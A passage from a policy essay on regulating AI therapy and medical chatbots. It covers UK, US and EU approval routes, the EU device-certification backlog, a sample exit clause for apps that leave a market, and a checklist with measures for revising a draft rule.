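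The MHRA's AI Airlock, which is already running, is a regulatory sandbox where companies work with the regulator to find out how to test and monitor AI devices. Its third phase opened for applications in October with three more years of funding, and will focus on monitoring devices after hospitals start to use them. A place in the programme doesn't replace approval. The Airlock helps the regulator learn what to require, but each round has taken only a handful of products, so it can't handle a whole market.

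The MHRA also plans a separate airlock for digital mental health tools. It is part of a programme that runs to autumn 2028 and has £2 million from the health charity Wellcome. If Slingshot AI wants to bring Ash back to Britain, the airlock would be a natural place to ask what evidence it needs. The agency is also working with the British Standards Institution on a standard for clinical evidence, covering comparison groups, safety and length of follow-up. That standard could matter more than the airlock, because every developer could use it.

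### A federal route for products that talk to patients

The diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025 showed that a product with a language model can pass federal review. Its narrow design probably helped, because reviewers could test the fixed dosing algorithm separately from the conversation. At that time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

The FDA has authorised therapy apps with fixed lessons, such as Rejoyn for depression in 2024. A chatbot that writes its own replies is different enough that its maker would probably have to apply for a new type of device, with its own clinical trial, rather than rely on its similarity to a device already on sale. The maker would also have to show that the trial's results still hold when the underlying model changes. The FDA lets companies agree a plan for future changes in advance, which works well for updates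 the company controls but is less useful if the app depends on another developer's model and that developer retires it.

A therapy company could copy the diabetes app's design. Clinicians would write the exercises, fixed rules would choose among them, and the language model would handle only the conversation in between. This product would be much easier to test, but it might feel dated, like the scripted chatbots that came before ChatGPT. Approving it wouldn't protect many people if they still preferred ChatGPT.

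The FDA has also begun a pilot that is closer to Utah's approach. Under TEMPO, announced in December 2025, the agency can hold off enforcing some requirements for selected digital devices while their makers collect data from patients. The pilot covers behavioural health, among other areas. For a company in Woebot's position, this may be more useful than another guidance document, since the company could earn money before paying for a full application. Critics can fairly object that patients use the product before anyone has shown that it works. Whether this is acceptable depends on how quickly the agency would notice harm and stop the product.

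### Later and lighter rules in the EU

A government can also keep products available by loosening or delaying its requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. The technical standards that firms would use to show compliance were not ready. AI in medical devices would have until August 2028 to comply instead of August 2027. By June 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to defer key obligations.

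In December 2025, the Commission proposed a larger change for medical devices. It would move them to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission could later write similar requirements into medical device law.

Supporters of the change argue that device makers already have to prove safety and performance, often to an outside assessor, and that a second set of requirements adds cost but little protection. A small firm also can't design a product to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet. These are good arguments for a delay with a fixed end date while officials finish the standards.

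The case for keeping the duties is that the AI Act has specific requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, which device law covers more generally. If the Commission removes these requirements before it has written replacements, patients could go without their protection for years. Repeated delays also disadvantage the firms that prepared on time and encourage the others to wait.

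Neither change would much help people who use wellbeing apps or ChatGPT, which already fall outside the Act's high-risk duties for medical products. OpenEvidence left Europe five months after the Commission proposed a delay, and blamed the AI Act. A delay that was already law might have done more to persuade it to stay, but it would still have had to deal with medical device law.

### Strict standards or slow assessors

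The EU's Medical Devices Regulation shows how a rule can drive out products that might have met its standards. It began to apply in May 2021 and required makers to have many existing devices certified again, with better evidence, by May 2024. By October 2022, the private assessors who certify devices, called notified bodies, had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, according to figures the European Commission gave when it proposed extending the deadline. Around 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

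Those figures point to a shortage of assessors, but they don't show that the standard was reasonable. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, more than half of manufacturers planned to drop some products. Their reasons may have included the queue for assessment, the cost of new evidence or weak sales, and a trade body that wants the law changed has little incentive to separate them.

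A regulator can distinguish withdrawals caused by delays from those caused by the standard by recording the stage at which each product left. If a firm applied on time with complete evidence and left while it was waiting, the queue is the likely cause. If an assessor examined the product and refused it, either the refusal was right or the standard was too strict, and someone has to review the refusal to find out which. A firm that never applied is harder to classify, and the regulator should ask what it expected the evidence and the wait to cost.

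In 2023 the EU gave device makers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to comply with the same safety requirements. To qualify, they had to apply to an assessor and sign an agreement with it by set dates in 2024. The extension also works as a rough test of why products disappear. Products that survived because of it had mainly needed time, while those that disappeared anyway had some other problem.

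Some devices also had a problem that more assessors wouldn't fix. Children's heart specialists warned that they could lose catheters used on newborns, because so few babies need them that a maker could never recover the cost of a large study. In 2024 an EU advisory group issued guidance that lets makers of devices for rare conditions start with limited clinical data and collect more once the device is in use. A therapy app for a small group, such as deaf teenagers, might need similar treatment.

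Utah may also face a queue, since the state's slides mention about 40 new pilot proposals. If the office could assess ten a year, the last company would wait four years, longer than many start-ups can survive. Letting every applicant operate during the wait would make assessing them pointless. A regulator could let products already on sale continue if they pass a quick crisis test, and hire more assessors to review the rest.

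### Duties on firms that leave

Woebot's users had roughly two months' notice that the app would close, while Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores without any public explanation.

Clinicians have duties to patients they stop treating. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, doctors who end a relationship with a patient should give enough notice for the patient to find someone else. Under the American Psychological Association's code, psychologists should offer counselling about the ending and suggest other providers where appropriate. Since January 2025, EU law has required medical device makers to give six months' warning before they stop supplying a device, if the gap could seriously harm patients. They must warn the authorities and the hospitals and distributors they supply directly.

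| | Clinician | Device maker in the EU | Wellbeing app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Enough time to find another clinician | Normally six months if patients could come to serious harm | Usually none beyond contract and consumer law |
| Records | Patients can normally get a copy | Maker keeps technical records | Users can request their data in the EU and UK; US rights vary by state |
| Referral | Expected where appropriate | None | None |
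| After leaving | Must not abandon a patient who needs urgent care | Must keep monitoring devices still in use | Can usually switch off the service |

Either side can end Utah's agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. Doctronic then has 30 days to send the state a written report, but the termination clause doesn't require it to warn patients, some of whom may depend on the company for their next supply of heart medicine.

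An exit clause for a mental health product could read as follows. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any existing law.

1. A provider that stops offering the product in this state must give users 60 days' notice, in wording approved by the regulator, and stop accepting new users immediately.
2. It must let users download their conversations and a one-page summary of what they were working on.
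3. It must list services that are taking new clients, and offer a call from a trained person to anyone who showed signs of danger in the past 30 days.
4. It must keep crisis features working until the last day, and leave a page with crisis contacts for six months afterwards.
5. It must invite a random sample of users to take part in an independent follow-up study.
6. The regulator may order an immediate stop if the product is dangerous. The third and fourth duties still apply as far as they can.

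Requiring approved wording would prevent a repeat of the farewell messages that asked users to campaign against the law. The company could still make its case elsewhere, but not in a message that reaches some users as they lose their only support.

Requiring a departing therapy app to refer its users to therapists may achieve little by itself, since many users already know how to find one. An appointment next week would help them more than a list of names, but an app company can't supply that appointment. A state that bans therapy apps could reserve some places at public clinics for former users in the first few months after the ban.

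Data export has a drawback too. After the app stops, a user could paste a year of conversations with it into ChatGPT to continue there without explaining everything again, but this would give another company a detailed record of their mental health. The short summary in the second duty reduces this risk.

The duties also need guaranteed funding, because firms often leave when they have run out of money. Suppose a specialist firm has 20,000 users in a state and spends $3 a month on each. Sixty days of service would cost $120,000. A state could require a deposit or insurance for that amount. Because the requirement would grow with the number of users, it wouldn't burden a small firm much more than a large one. But if the deposit were too high, it would give firms another reason not to enter.

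Finally, the rule has to give firms time to leave properly. The Illinois ban took effect as soon as the governor signed it, so a company that kept its app open for 60 days to help users find alternatives would have risked a penalty for each day. A ban could let existing users keep using an app for a limited time. An exit clause should also apply when a firm keeps the software but drops a protection, for example by removing its on-call clinicians and calling the app a self-care tool.

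### A checklist for a draft rule

1. **Coverage.** Run the same ten conversations through the definition under three product descriptions. If the result changes only because the description does, redraft it.
2. **Route in.** Say what evidence would allow a careful product to operate. If nothing would, say so openly and plan for every covered product to leave.
3. **Pass marks.** Set the number of cases, the errors that count as serious and the standard for moving to lighter supervision before the first company applies.
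4. **Changes.** Decide which updates to a model require new tests.
5. **Assessors.** Divide the expected applications by the number that staff can assess in a year. Fund more staff or stagger the deadlines if the wait exceeds six months.
6. **General-purpose tools.** Start their crisis duties no later than the date on which specialist products may begin to leave.
7. **Exit.** Include notice, a wind-down period, and a deposit or insurance to pay for them.
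8. **Measurement.** Begin at least six months before the rule takes effect, in the state and in similar places without the rule.
9. **Revision.** Name the person who must act on the results, and the date.

The triggers below are examples. A legislature should choose its own before it sees any data, or each side will later pick the number that suits it.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule | What should trigger revision |
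|---|---|---|---|
| Products on sale | List every covered app and save its description | Repeat monthly and ask each firm that leaves why | A fifth of firms change their labels without changing the product: redraft the coverage |
| Time to a decision | Forecast the queue | Record each application, decision and exit | The median wait passes six months, or most exits happen in the queue: add assessors and keep the standard |
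| Products that pass | Test a few existing products against the draft standard | Count passes and refusals | None passes in 18 months: have outside experts review the refusals |
| Where users go | Survey a random sample of users | Repeat after two weeks, three months and six months | Displacement exceeds the estimated break-even displacement: add support for users or change the rule |
| People with no help | Record their share in the same survey | Compare with similar states | Their share rises 5 percentage points more than elsewhere: pay for other services |
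| Crisis replies | Send the same test messages to specialist and general tools | Repeat every three months and after major updates | The tools that people moved to do clearly worse: strengthen the duties on those tools |
| Serious harm | Collect incident reports and crisis-service figures | Continue, with an independent review of each death | One credible report of a repeated dangerous failure: investigate at once, whatever the averages show |

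A small state won't have enough users to measure every row precisely. It can still save the product listings, time its own decisions and send test messages to chatbots, all of which cost little. It would do better to run the user surveys jointly with other states than to publish a figure based on 40 replies.

The state should also make the rule stricter if products that passed the test keep failing in use, even if no company has left. It can do this by raising the standard or lengthening the supervised stage.
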